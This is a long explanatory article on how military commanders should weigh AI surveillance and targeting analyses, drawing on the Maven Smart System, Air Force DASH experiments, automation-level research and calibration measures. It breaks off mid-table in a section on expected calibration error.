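# When a Military Commander Should Trust an AI Surveillance Analysis and When to Ask an Expert

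## From sensor data to a commander's decision

Military surveillance produces more video, imagery, radar data and intercepted signals than people can examine, so armed forces use artificial intelligence to do the first sorting and, in some cases, much more. An analysis tool, also called an AI decision-support system, is software that turns surveillance data into detections, identifications, assessments or recommendations for a human. Its output ultimately goes to a commander, the officer who has the authority to decide and is responsible for the result. Analysts, who are trained to interpret intelligence, usually work between the tool and the commander.

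With an AI analysis tool, a person still makes the decision, unlike with a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Task & Purpose reported that US commanders describe AI as supporting, but not controlling, the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Someone therefore has to judge whether to accept each of the tool's outputs as it stands.

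### One formation, step by step

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, opens with an invented case. A sensor network picks up a group of armored vehicles in a contested valley. The formation looks routine, but a pattern-recognition model flags it because the vehicles are too far apart for a defense and too irregularly spaced for an attack. Soldiers in the operations center think the formation may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defenses or long-range artillery. They set the model to look for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit either explanation, and the model searches earlier reporting for a precedent.

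*JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint manual on targeting, would class the vehicles at this point as only an "emerging target." An emerging target may turn out to be nothing, or something that belongs on the list of protected places. If it stays unknown, the staff keeps looking.

Next, staff identify the vehicles by pointing more sensors at them to confirm what they are and exactly where they are. "Positive identification" is based on the object's own appearance, emissions, and response to an electronic friend-or-foe query. The tool can propose a label, such as "tank," and an analyst can then check it against the same footage. Pfaff calls trust in this kind of output straightforward in concept but difficult in practice.

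The staff also compares the object with the force's existing records. An electronic target folder holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on each potential target. The no-strike list holds entities protected by law or the rules of engagement, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Software can do this matching very fast, but a match with an old record may be out of date.

Then someone has to work out what the formation means. The footage can't settle this, because no sensor measures whether a formation is a feint. The command's intelligence officer is responsible for assessing the enemy. A tool may suggest possible explanations, but nobody can check an enemy's intent the way an analyst checks a vehicle type.

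Before a target reaches the commander for approval, it may go through vetting and must go through validation. Vetting checks whether the intelligence is right about what the object is, what it does and where it is. Under the US Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), the intelligence officer coordinates vetting, which does not cover compliance with the law of war. Validation checks the target against the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance. Targeting staff present the validation after consulting planners and the judge advocate, the command's military lawyer.

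In the joint process, vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional. *JP 3-60* reserves it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterization or of having both military and civilian uses, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. Lawyers work largely from the identification they receive, so if a tool mislabels a building, an analyst agrees and nobody asks for vetting, a careful, soundly reasoned legal review can still approve the wrong building.

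Finally, staff match weapons to the target, certified personnel estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, and the targeting team recommends an option to the commander, who approves, rejects or changes it. *FM 3-60* gives commanders final authority over targeting and how much risk to accept, though they can delegate approvals.

By then the commander mostly sees summaries. For planned strikes, staff condense each target folder into a brief and present it with the weapons required, the estimated collateral damage and the chance that the weapon reaches the target. The commander learns of any doubt about the original detection only if everyone who condensed the folder kept it in. There may be less to condense for targets that appear during an operation, because staff may not have characterized them in the same detail.

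### The Maven Smart System

The main example of an analysis tool in military use is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the data company Palantir develops. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds and swiveled between eight disconnected screens.

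Maven puts drone video, satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence and written reports on one map. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown significantly since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

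Analysts review the labels. A user can then select a detection, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result, all in the same interface that shows the evidence.

Maven also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to CSIS, they answer analysts' questions in ordinary language, find patterns across thousands of detections, and help interpret the enemy's intent and develop courses of action. For much of this work, an analyst has no footage to check the answer against. Such uses are increasing. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software agents built for the recommendation step.

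Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations for a region or function) was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The number of users doubled during the war in Iran, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to figures a Pentagon official gave at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Under an October agreement, all Marine Corps commands, including the reserves, can have accounts (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO allies also use the system.

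User numbers are a better measure of how widely the software has spread than of how well headquarters have integrated it into their work. Anonymous sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the Pentagon has disclosed very little about progress beyond fragmented deployments.

The gains in speed are large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had drawn on more than 2,000. Harper reported that in 2026 Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days.

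None of these figures is an error rate. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor, but its evidence is about throughput. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of the technology in Somalia reduced harm, and civilian harm rose when the US introduced it. That doesn't show that the software caused the rise, and today's Maven does far more than those first experiments. Still, it's a reason not to infer accuracy from the speed figures.

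### Acting, checking or asking

A commander who receives an analysis can act on it, have it checked, or seek expert context. Checking means re-examining the evidence or collecting more, as when a second analyst reviews the footage, a drone makes another pass, or an intelligence agency vets the target. Expert context is knowledge that bears on the analysis but is not in the tool's data, such as local history, land use, enemy habits or the condition of a sensor.

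Checking an AI's analysis and asking an expert catch different mistakes. In Pfaff's valley, a second analyst could confirm that the vehicles are armored and oddly spaced, but it might take someone who has driven through the valley to know that only a few patches of ground are firm enough to park on, in which case the odd spacing means nothing. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, argues that because records of actual combat are scarce, traditional intelligence methods that draw on a richer understanding of the context can be worth more than a model's prediction.

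The commander still makes the decision under either option. Vetting responses are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty, and *JP 3-60* states that they do not restrict the authority to strike. Preparing them takes time and occupies people who could be examining something else.

Whatever the commander does, the advice was either right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | Commander follows the advice | Commander rejects the advice |
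|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The force gains speed or sees something it would have missed | Under-reliance: the force loses a correct warning or identification |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error becomes an action, or a failure to act | Human judgment stops the error |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of over-reliance, or automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on incorrect output. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because when no yellow box appears, nothing prompts the person to look or make a decision.

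Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's output when it is right. It can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

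Two cautions apply to the table. First, a single case of following bad advice doesn't prove a bad habit. A commander who sensibly follows a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will also follow it the five times it is wrong, unless something distinguishes those five in advance. Second, the rows are clearly distinct only for questions with a checkable answer. Whether a vehicle is a tank can be checked, but Pfaff points out that a plan that fails may have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeds may have rested on a spurious correlation.

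### Why the choice is hard

The volume of data that made these tools attractive also makes it impractical for people to check everything. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. According to Terrill, US officials say Maven helps process about 6 million pages of text a day. Staff can re-examine some of what the tool flags, but almost none of what it doesn't flag.

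Time is short as well. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Staffs can prepare targets well in advance, so that average doesn't show how long anyone had to think about each one. According to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), Israel "banks" targets before a conflict in AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them.

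Preparing files in advance lets staff do the work at a calmer time, but the files then age. *FM 3-60* calls for staff to revisit vetting and validation when new intelligence arrives or the situation changes, which is a lot of work at a thousand files a day. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September 2026 hearing warned that targeting may now outpace human checking. The concern was already public after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Livingstone (2026) covered that March in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

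Commanders need time to keep control of an AI system as well as to check its analysis thoroughly. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a NATO working group that listed conditions for meaningful human control, including time to engage with a system and alter its behavior, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An officer who can only approve or reject an analysis before time runs out meets few of these conditions.

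Finally, AI errors can be hard to notice because, as Kahn and colleagues note, they are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. An image model working over terrain unlike its training data can still draw a neat box around the wrong object. A confidence score beside the box helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the tool is right. CSET describes how language models can also present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, so asking a language model to explain itself may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

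## Dividing the reasoning between commander, analysts and machine

The more of the reasoning people still do themselves, the more likely they are to notice a plausible error. An analyst who has watched a warehouse all night may realize that the trucks the tool flagged deliver bread, but an officer who sees only a recommendation to strike the warehouse won't know that unless someone tells them.

### Four stages, and how far a machine goes in each

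*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a widely used way to describe the division. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Their choice matters, according to the paper, because automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

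The levels within a stage run from fully manual to fully autonomous. Sheridan and William Verplank had already described ten levels for the choosing stage in 1978. At the lowest level, the machine offers no help. At higher levels it lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. Higher still, it acts if the person approves, then acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level it decides everything and ignores the person. The analysis stage has levels too. A tool can highlight every vehicle for an analyst to classify, or classify them all and report only a count.

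Real systems mix levels of automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles. It is highly automated in gathering information, analyzing it and selecting a response, but a human keeps control of carrying the response out.

Suppose a brigade has a drone over that warehouse for eight hours and wants to know whether the enemy stores ammunition there. Each further stage of the analysis that the machine takes over leaves less of the reasoning to the human.

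| Machine takes over | What reaches the human | What the human still knows | What the human can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Eight hours of video | What came and went, and when cloud hid the road | Whatever a tired viewer missed |
| Gathering | Twenty clips | What each truck looked like and what the men unloaded | What happened in the footage the tool left out |
| Gathering and analysis | "Probable ammunition depot," with a score | The conclusion, plus the clips if anyone opens them | Which details led to the conclusion, and whether a bakery would have scored the same |
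| Gathering, analysis and choice | A ranked list of ways to strike the depot | What the tool recommends | Whether another look would have been better than any of them |
| All four | A notice that the coordinates have gone to an artillery unit | That something has happened | Most of the above, in time to matter |

When the action is a strike, the last row describes an autonomous weapon. All the rows above it leave the decision to a human, so "a human decides" is an incomplete description of a system. The officer with the ranked list can ask for the clips, but has to suspect they're worth asking for and have time to watch them.

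The National Academies committee cites critics who consider levels of this kind unscientific and complain that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply that the levels force designers to spell out what "semi-autonomous" means, and that a level can change during a task. But Kaber concedes, and Jamieson and Skraaning agree, that models built on stages of information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. For example, an analyst who starts to suspect that the warehouse is a depot will point the camera differently, so the analysis changes what information is gathered. The stages are more reliable for listing what a person no longer sees than for predicting what a staff will do.

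### Wrong information and wrong decisions

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's 2007 experiment tested what happens when a machine moves from analyzing to choosing. As Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe it, participants saw a map of a simulated battlefield with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to engage it.

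Participants worked with one of four software aids. An information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the decision to the participant. The other three were decision aids, which either ranked all the possible pairings, showed only the top three, or showed only the best. The experimenters also set the decision aids' recommendations to be right either 80 percent or 60 percent of the time.

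When the aid was right, people made more accurate choices, and the benefit grew as the aid became more directive, with the single best answer helping most. Reliable decision aids also made people significantly faster, which is why armed forces want them. When the aid was wrong, accuracy dropped drastically under all three decision aids but not under the information aid.

Even the mildest decision aid, which showed all the pairings in order of preference, led people into error. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain that participants with an unranked list had to look at the underlying facts to work out how good each option was, and a ranking let them skip that step. People given the ranking may also have stopped looking for options that the aid didn't show.

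The loss was greater with the 80 percent aid than with the 60 percent one. Its errors were rarer, so people had less reason to expect them. In a hypothetical 100 engagements, the better aid would give 20 wrong recommendations and the worse aid 40. If people accepted all the good advice but caught none of the 20 errors and half of the 40, both groups would make 20 mistakes. The better aid would still save time, but it wouldn't make the decisions more accurate.

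Crocoll and Coury (1990) had earlier found a similar effect in a simulated air-defense task. Participants received either status information about a target or a recommended identification, and imperfect advice hurt their performance more when it came as a recommendation. This slightly complicates the four-stage scheme, in which a box labeled "tank" would count as analysis, because the recommendation in the experiment was also about what the target was. A label may affect people much as a recommendation does, even if nobody designed it as one. Maven's ranked list of aircraft for a strike is a clearer case, since it is a decision aid in Rovira's sense.

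Onnasch and colleagues combined such results from 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They wrote, as quoted by the National Academies committee, that "More automation yields better human-system performance when all is well", but that people also come to depend on it and may do worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analyzing information to selecting actions.

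Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude from this evidence that command systems can automate information gathering and analysis to a very high level if necessary, but should automate decisions only to a moderate level unless the tool is perfectly reliable. The National Academies committee largely agrees. It expects AI that helps people understand events to be the most useful kind and the least likely to leave them unable to step in.

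The first half of that rule is weaker for surveillance, though. One argument for information aids is that they leave the raw data visible. In Rovira's simulation the whole battlefield fitted into one window, so participants could always check it themselves. Nobody using Maven can look at everything it has processed. If the tool labels a bakery as a depot and the staff never reopen the footage, the commander's freedom to weigh the options doesn't protect against the mistake. Heavy automation of analysis is defensible where someone can easily go back to the evidence and does so.

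In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and a machine together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to do better than the human alone when the human was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

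Those experiments tested AI systems much weaker than today's, and a headquarters will be in the unfavorable case more often as its tools improve. The results don't justify removing the human, because experiments with a known right answer don't measure the value of knowing, for example, that the brigade moved its own trucks to that warehouse yesterday. But they do count against the common assumption that adding a human reviewer to a good tool can only make it safer, since a reviewer with no extra information and little time may mostly add noise.

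### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most detailed recent military figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first sprint, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025. Two more followed that year, each with six industry teams and one military team.

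In DASH 2, held that summer, developers watched battle-management crews work unaided and then built tools to help them choose the best available weapon system to destroy a target. DASH 3, in September, added Canadian and British operators, and its tools had the harder job of producing courses of action with several steps, such as a long-range attack with refueling and air-defense suppression, or a plan for moving aircraft to other bases.

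| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine's time** | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| **Humans' time** | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| **Quality of the options** | Machine on par with humans | 97 percent workable for the best tool, 48 percent for humans |

The DASH 3 figures come from an Air Force release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). Most of the DASH 2 figures come from the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The human time for DASH 2 comes from an interview with Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the series, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

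The speed advantage is so large that objections to the method are unlikely to remove it. The advantage in number of options is less clear. Officially, the machines in DASH 2 generated 30 times as many options as the human teams, but General Claude recalled ten from the machines and three from the humans. The two figures may have been counting different things. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, an officer would need five hours to review a single problem, so in practice the officer would see only those the software ranked highest. Having so many options therefore makes a headquarters more likely to rely on the software's ranking, the kind of aid that did the most damage in Rovira's experiment when it was wrong.

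The DASH 3 quality figures compare the best tool, at 97 percent, with typical human performance, at 48 percent. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Henley also gives no score for plans that a human had corrected, so we can't tell whether the team beat the machine alone. In DASH 2, a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. It's encouraging that developers can fix a tool so quickly, but a little worrying that so much can depend on one setting.

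General Claude was more guarded than the press releases. He said that not all the machine's options in DASH 2 were workable and that a human would have to check them "for the foreseeable future". For example, the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An experienced operator who knew about the clouds would spot that kind of mistake at once. In DASH 3, the simulation still couldn't fully include weather, so the organizers introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to avoid such mistakes.

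Neither sprint directly tested surveillance analysis. The crews in DASH 2 started with a target that somebody had already identified, so a tool could score perfectly by matching an excellent weapon to the wrong building. Col. John Ohlund, who led the series, said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, and operators' trust grew as they used the tools. Whether that growing trust is good depends on how operators treat wrong options, but the published results don't include how often people accepted a bad option, which Rovira measured.

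One operator, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build on. That is better than a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, because a crew can see that an incomplete plan needs more work, while the tool's wrong answers look as finished as its right ones.

The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes a July 2026 sprint in which teams built tools to automate recommendations for action against targets. Host (2026) reported in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that a related experiment produced faster decisions and better human-machine teaming.

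### Twenty people in place of two thousand

In the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, about 20 people did the work of more than 2,000, a saving in staff rather than time. Pfaff, who observed the corps' experiments for four years, writes more cautiously that 20 people did what had once required "significantly more". Both accounts raise the question of what the other people used to do, and in particular which of them were doing checks.

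Pfaff describes how targeting worked without AI. Staff reviewed sensor data by hand. Separate sections, often poorly connected, handled radio signals, supply movements and other indicators, and they combined their findings through conversations, repeated briefings and manual work to resolve conflicts. The Army's targeting manual lists 26 roles in the process. Pfaff complains that this process was slow and gave the enemy time to move.

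Some of those people were presumably carrying information from one system to another. Software can do that work with fewer typing errors and no loss of judgment. Others may have been serving as informal checks. A signals analyst who briefs an imagery analyst has to explain why a building looks like a headquarters, and the imagery analyst can answer that nobody has parked there for a month. Such briefings are inefficient partly because they give people a chance to disagree. If software merges the two reports before the analysts talk, nobody has to explain their reasoning and the objection may never come up.

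A headcount doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of work. To judge what the corps gave up, we would want to know how many of the 2,000 examined evidence independently, how often they stopped a target, and how many of the 20 still do either. An exercise is also a poor way to find out what was lost, because wrong identifications that a second section would have caught may be rare, and they matter most when there are people in the buildings.

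Pfaff concludes that the human's job has changed. The machine sorts the data, connects the signals and suggests explanations. The staff spend less time assembling information and more time testing what it means, deciding what matters and judging how much risk to accept. He explains the change using the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions. AI lets a force observe more, but its deeper effect is on orienting, the step in which the staff connect what they see to the terrain, the enemy's habits and their own purpose. AI can speed up that step, but it can also distort it, for instance if the staff treat a probability as a certainty.

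Pfaff divides the work using a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data and computing power often help to find. More data may not settle a mystery, such as what an enemy intends. On this view, machines should do most of the work on puzzles, while commanders remain responsible for judgments about mysteries.

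Pfaff adds that no one person in a headquarters holds all the knowledge. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins had made the same point about ship navigation, where the crew work together with charts and instruments to fix a position, and no single sailor does the whole calculation. So Pfaff wants designers to judge the whole arrangement of people, tools and procedures, not just the model's accuracy.

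This is a convincing description of where the work is going, but it's less clear that people interpret information well when they no longer assemble it. In the warehouse case, "are these military trucks?" is a puzzle and "why do they come at night?" is a mystery. An analyst who counts the trucks by hand may notice that they ride low on the way out and high on the way in, which is odd for a depot that is filling up. Working on the puzzle has then given the analyst a clue to the mystery. If a machine does the counting and nobody asks it how low the trucks ride, the analyst misses that clue.

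Pfaff warns that people who hand over cognitive work may lose sight of how the machine reached its conclusions, and so become less able to notice when an output doesn't fit the situation. He compares the risk to a story about Natufian hunters, who learned that a gazelle herd needs only a few males and so killed the largest males, until the animals grew too small to feed them. A tool that saves analysts effort today could likewise erode the skill it relies on. He also notes that generative models may begin to infer a formation's purpose, so the machine's role may not stay limited to solving puzzles.

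He proposes accepting the paradox and designing around it, with systems that alert people to new risks and improve through feedback. That aim is reasonable, but he supports it with an argument about design, not a measured result. He calls the slow, fragmented process he contrasts with AI "an intentional straw man" and says many current headquarters fall somewhere in between. The monograph does not show that staffs relieved of assembling the picture have become better at interpreting it.

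### Fixed and changing divisions

In the arrangement described so far, a designer decides in advance how to divide the reasoning. This is useful in a headquarters because everyone knows who does what, staff can train for it, and investigators can later establish whether the machine or a person made a particular judgment.

Its main weakness is that the workload varies. The psychologist Earl Wiener described "clumsy" automation, which adds work when people are busy and helps when they don't need it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of an airliner's flight-management system that the crew must reprogram in the last minutes of descent when air traffic control changes the runway. A surveillance tool that asks an analyst to confirm every detection has the same flaw. The requests help keep the analyst alert on a quiet night, but during an offensive there are too many to handle.

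*Adaptive* automation shifts tasks between human and machine as conditions change. Hilburn and colleagues tried this in 1997 with military air traffic controllers and a tool that calculated aircraft descent paths. Measurements of pupils and heart rate showed a lower workload when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time.

A later experiment by Parasuraman and others (2007) was closer to surveillance. Each participant identified targets from a drone's view, rerouted a ground robot, answered messages and watched a map for changes. One group worked manually. A second received automatic target recognition at a set point in the mission, regardless of how they were doing, and a third received it only if they were noticing fewer than half of the changes on the map. Both automated groups noticed more changes than the manual group and reported a lower workload, and the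 third group noticed the most. So the timing of help can matter as well as the amount. These measures covered attention and workload, but not whether participants would have caught a misidentified target.

Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that users may be unable to predict what an adaptive system will do. An analyst who isn't sure whether the machine is labeling vehicles, for example, may assume that it is. Skilled operators may also resent a computer that decides when they need help. That help may come late, because detecting overload from a person's performance can take anywhere from tens of seconds to many minutes. Physiological signals are faster, but as of 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they would work in rough field conditions.

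Letting the human do the switching, which researchers call *adaptable* automation, removes most of the surprise. According to the National Academies committee, a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found few studies comparing the two approaches, but those studies generally favored adaptable automation on workload, performance and users' preference. But deciding what to delegate is itself work, and the people who most need to delegate may be too busy to do it.

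Researchers have since applied the adaptive idea to intelligence analysts. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes an "Autonomous Manager" that Mary Frame and Alan Boydstun built for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The system moves tasks between an analyst and the automation according to how well each task is going and physiological signs of the analyst's workload. Frame and Boydstun tested its logic in simulation, which let them try far more scenarios than studies with human subjects would have, but no real analysts used the system in those tests.

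A tool could instead divide cases by its own confidence, keeping the easy ones and passing the doubtful ones to a human, which is called deferral. This can conflict with dividing cases by workload. Suppose the enemy attacks with vehicles the tool has rarely seen. Its confidence falls, so it should pass more cases to the analysts, but they are already overwhelmed, and a workload rule would send more cases to the tool. A system that follows only the workload rule will therefore give the tool the most authority in the situations it handles worst.

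The Air Force lets its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System take control of a fighter jet without the pilot's permission when the jet is about to fly into the ground. The National Academies committee reports that the system has been credited with saving several lives but may also make pilots complacent. Automatic control works here because the trigger is a physical event the aircraft can measure and almost any recovery is better than a crash. Surveillance analysis rarely meets either condition, because it seldom has a clear trigger or a safe fallback.

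For command systems, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend starting with systems that leave authority with the operator. The machine could ask permission before taking over a task, or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. Only the second lets it take over when the operator is too busy to answer. They also suggest letting operators set the conditions before a mission, while they still have time to think. A staff might agree, for example, that the tool may sort trucks without asking when detections exceed 40 an hour, but that a person will still identify buildings however long the queue becomes.

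## What makes an analysis worth trusting

A staff that lets a tool sort trucks but not identify buildings has judged where the tool's answers are good enough to use. That judgment depends on whether anyone has measured the tool on this kind of question in these conditions, whether its data are current and complete, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether someone can check the answer. Doing well on one doesn't make up for failing another. For example, even an excellent tank detector can't show where tanks are now if its imagery is a month old.

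In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) offered commanders a framework for such questions that covers a tool's scope, its data, and how people work with it. CSET published a longer version of the paper in 2025.

### Tested conditions

Every accuracy figure comes from particular sensors, terrain, weather, objects and enemy behavior. The tool may do just as well under other conditions, but the figure is little evidence that it will. When the data a tool receives differs from the data it was built on, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily find them in images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. A shift can also happen over time in the same place. Models that forecast shopping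 and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

A small change in the sensor data can make an AI analysis unreliable. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program did well when the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, and the program was right only about 25 percent of the time.

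Simpson blamed the training data. A developer of driverless cars can fill gaps in the training data by filming more pedestrians, but nobody can easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, so developers increasingly generate artificial images. Probasco and colleagues caution that simulated data help only as far as the simulation is accurate, which is easier to achieve for missiles and tanks than for human decisions.

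Maven's developers ran into the same problem. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Because combat changes what a tank looks like, a detector can face conditions it wasn't tested in even when it stays on the same battlefield.

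No two valleys are the same, so a commander can't insist that a tool was tested in exactly the conditions where it will be used. The differences matter if they affect something the tool depends on, and with a neural network even the developers may not know what that is. Pfaff retells a well-known story about a classifier that was very good at telling huskies from wolves in one set of pictures. It was responding to snow in the background, so it would have failed on pictures taken in summer. Success across varied conditions is therefore better evidence than a long record in one place that a tool will work somewhere new. People only sometimes notice when a tool starts to fail in new conditions, and whether software can detect the change is a separate problem.

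Scope also includes the kind of question being asked. One narrow tool computes what ground an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point, and testers can check its answers against the terrain. Probasco and colleagues worry more about language-model products that companies demonstrate as an all-purpose "battle buddy," able to identify units, analyze intelligence, propose plans and send commands to vehicles. Nobody can test everything an officer might ask such a system, and the officer can easily type in a question that was never tested. Language models have improved enormously since 2024, but general ability is still no substitute for measured results on the task at hand.

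Pfaff gives the example of Scale Donovan, a planning assistant that cannot calculate movement over terrain. If an officer asked it how long a column would take to cross a valley, it would guess. Connecting the model to a route calculator could fix this, but the officer would still need to know whether it had used the calculator, because a guessed arrival time looks like a calculated one.

### Current and complete data

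Even within its tested conditions, a tool can produce a wrong answer from bad inputs. The simplest defect is old data, which is easy to miss because an analysis combines data of very different ages. Pfaff separates "situational" data, which arrive from sensors, from "foundational" data such as base maps, which change slowly and support everything else. Live drone video on top of an old map looks current, so staff need to know the age of the oldest record that the conclusion depends on, which the video's time stamp doesn't show.

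The strike on the school in Minab seems to have involved outdated maps. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long ago become civilian. Even a model that recognized buildings perfectly would not have corrected the maps.

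Data can also be skewed. Probasco and colleagues point out that friendly units with poor communications may not report their positions accurately, while a single sensor can supply so much of the data that both people and software give it too much weight. Ten detections from one radar, for example, don't independently confirm one another. Enemies also differ in how well they hide and deceive, so the ones a tool detects most clearly may just be the least careful.

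An empty part of the map is especially hard to interpret because it could mean that there is no enemy, that no sensor covers the area, or that the enemy is well camouflaged. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it suited offensives against targets in the open. A staff would therefore have little basis for treating unflagged ground as clear.

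No military data set will be complete, so a commander who waits for one will never act. It is more useful to ask whether the missing information could change the answer. If the staff want to know whether a warehouse holds ammunition, they can probably do without a weather report, but they may need a list of the town's bakeries, because the warehouse could belong to one.

### Calibrated confidence

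When a calibrated tool reports 90 percent confidence, it is right nine times in ten. The Air Force program was badly miscalibrated, because it was right about 25 percent of the time but its confidence was 90 percent. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy. That seems right, because if the program had reported 25 percent confidence, analysts could have used its answers as a list of places to look.

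One common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. Testers sort a tool's outputs into bands by stated confidence and find the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the outputs. The formula is the sum over all bands of (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|, where n is the number of outputs in the band and N is the total.

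| Stated confidence | Identifications | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |
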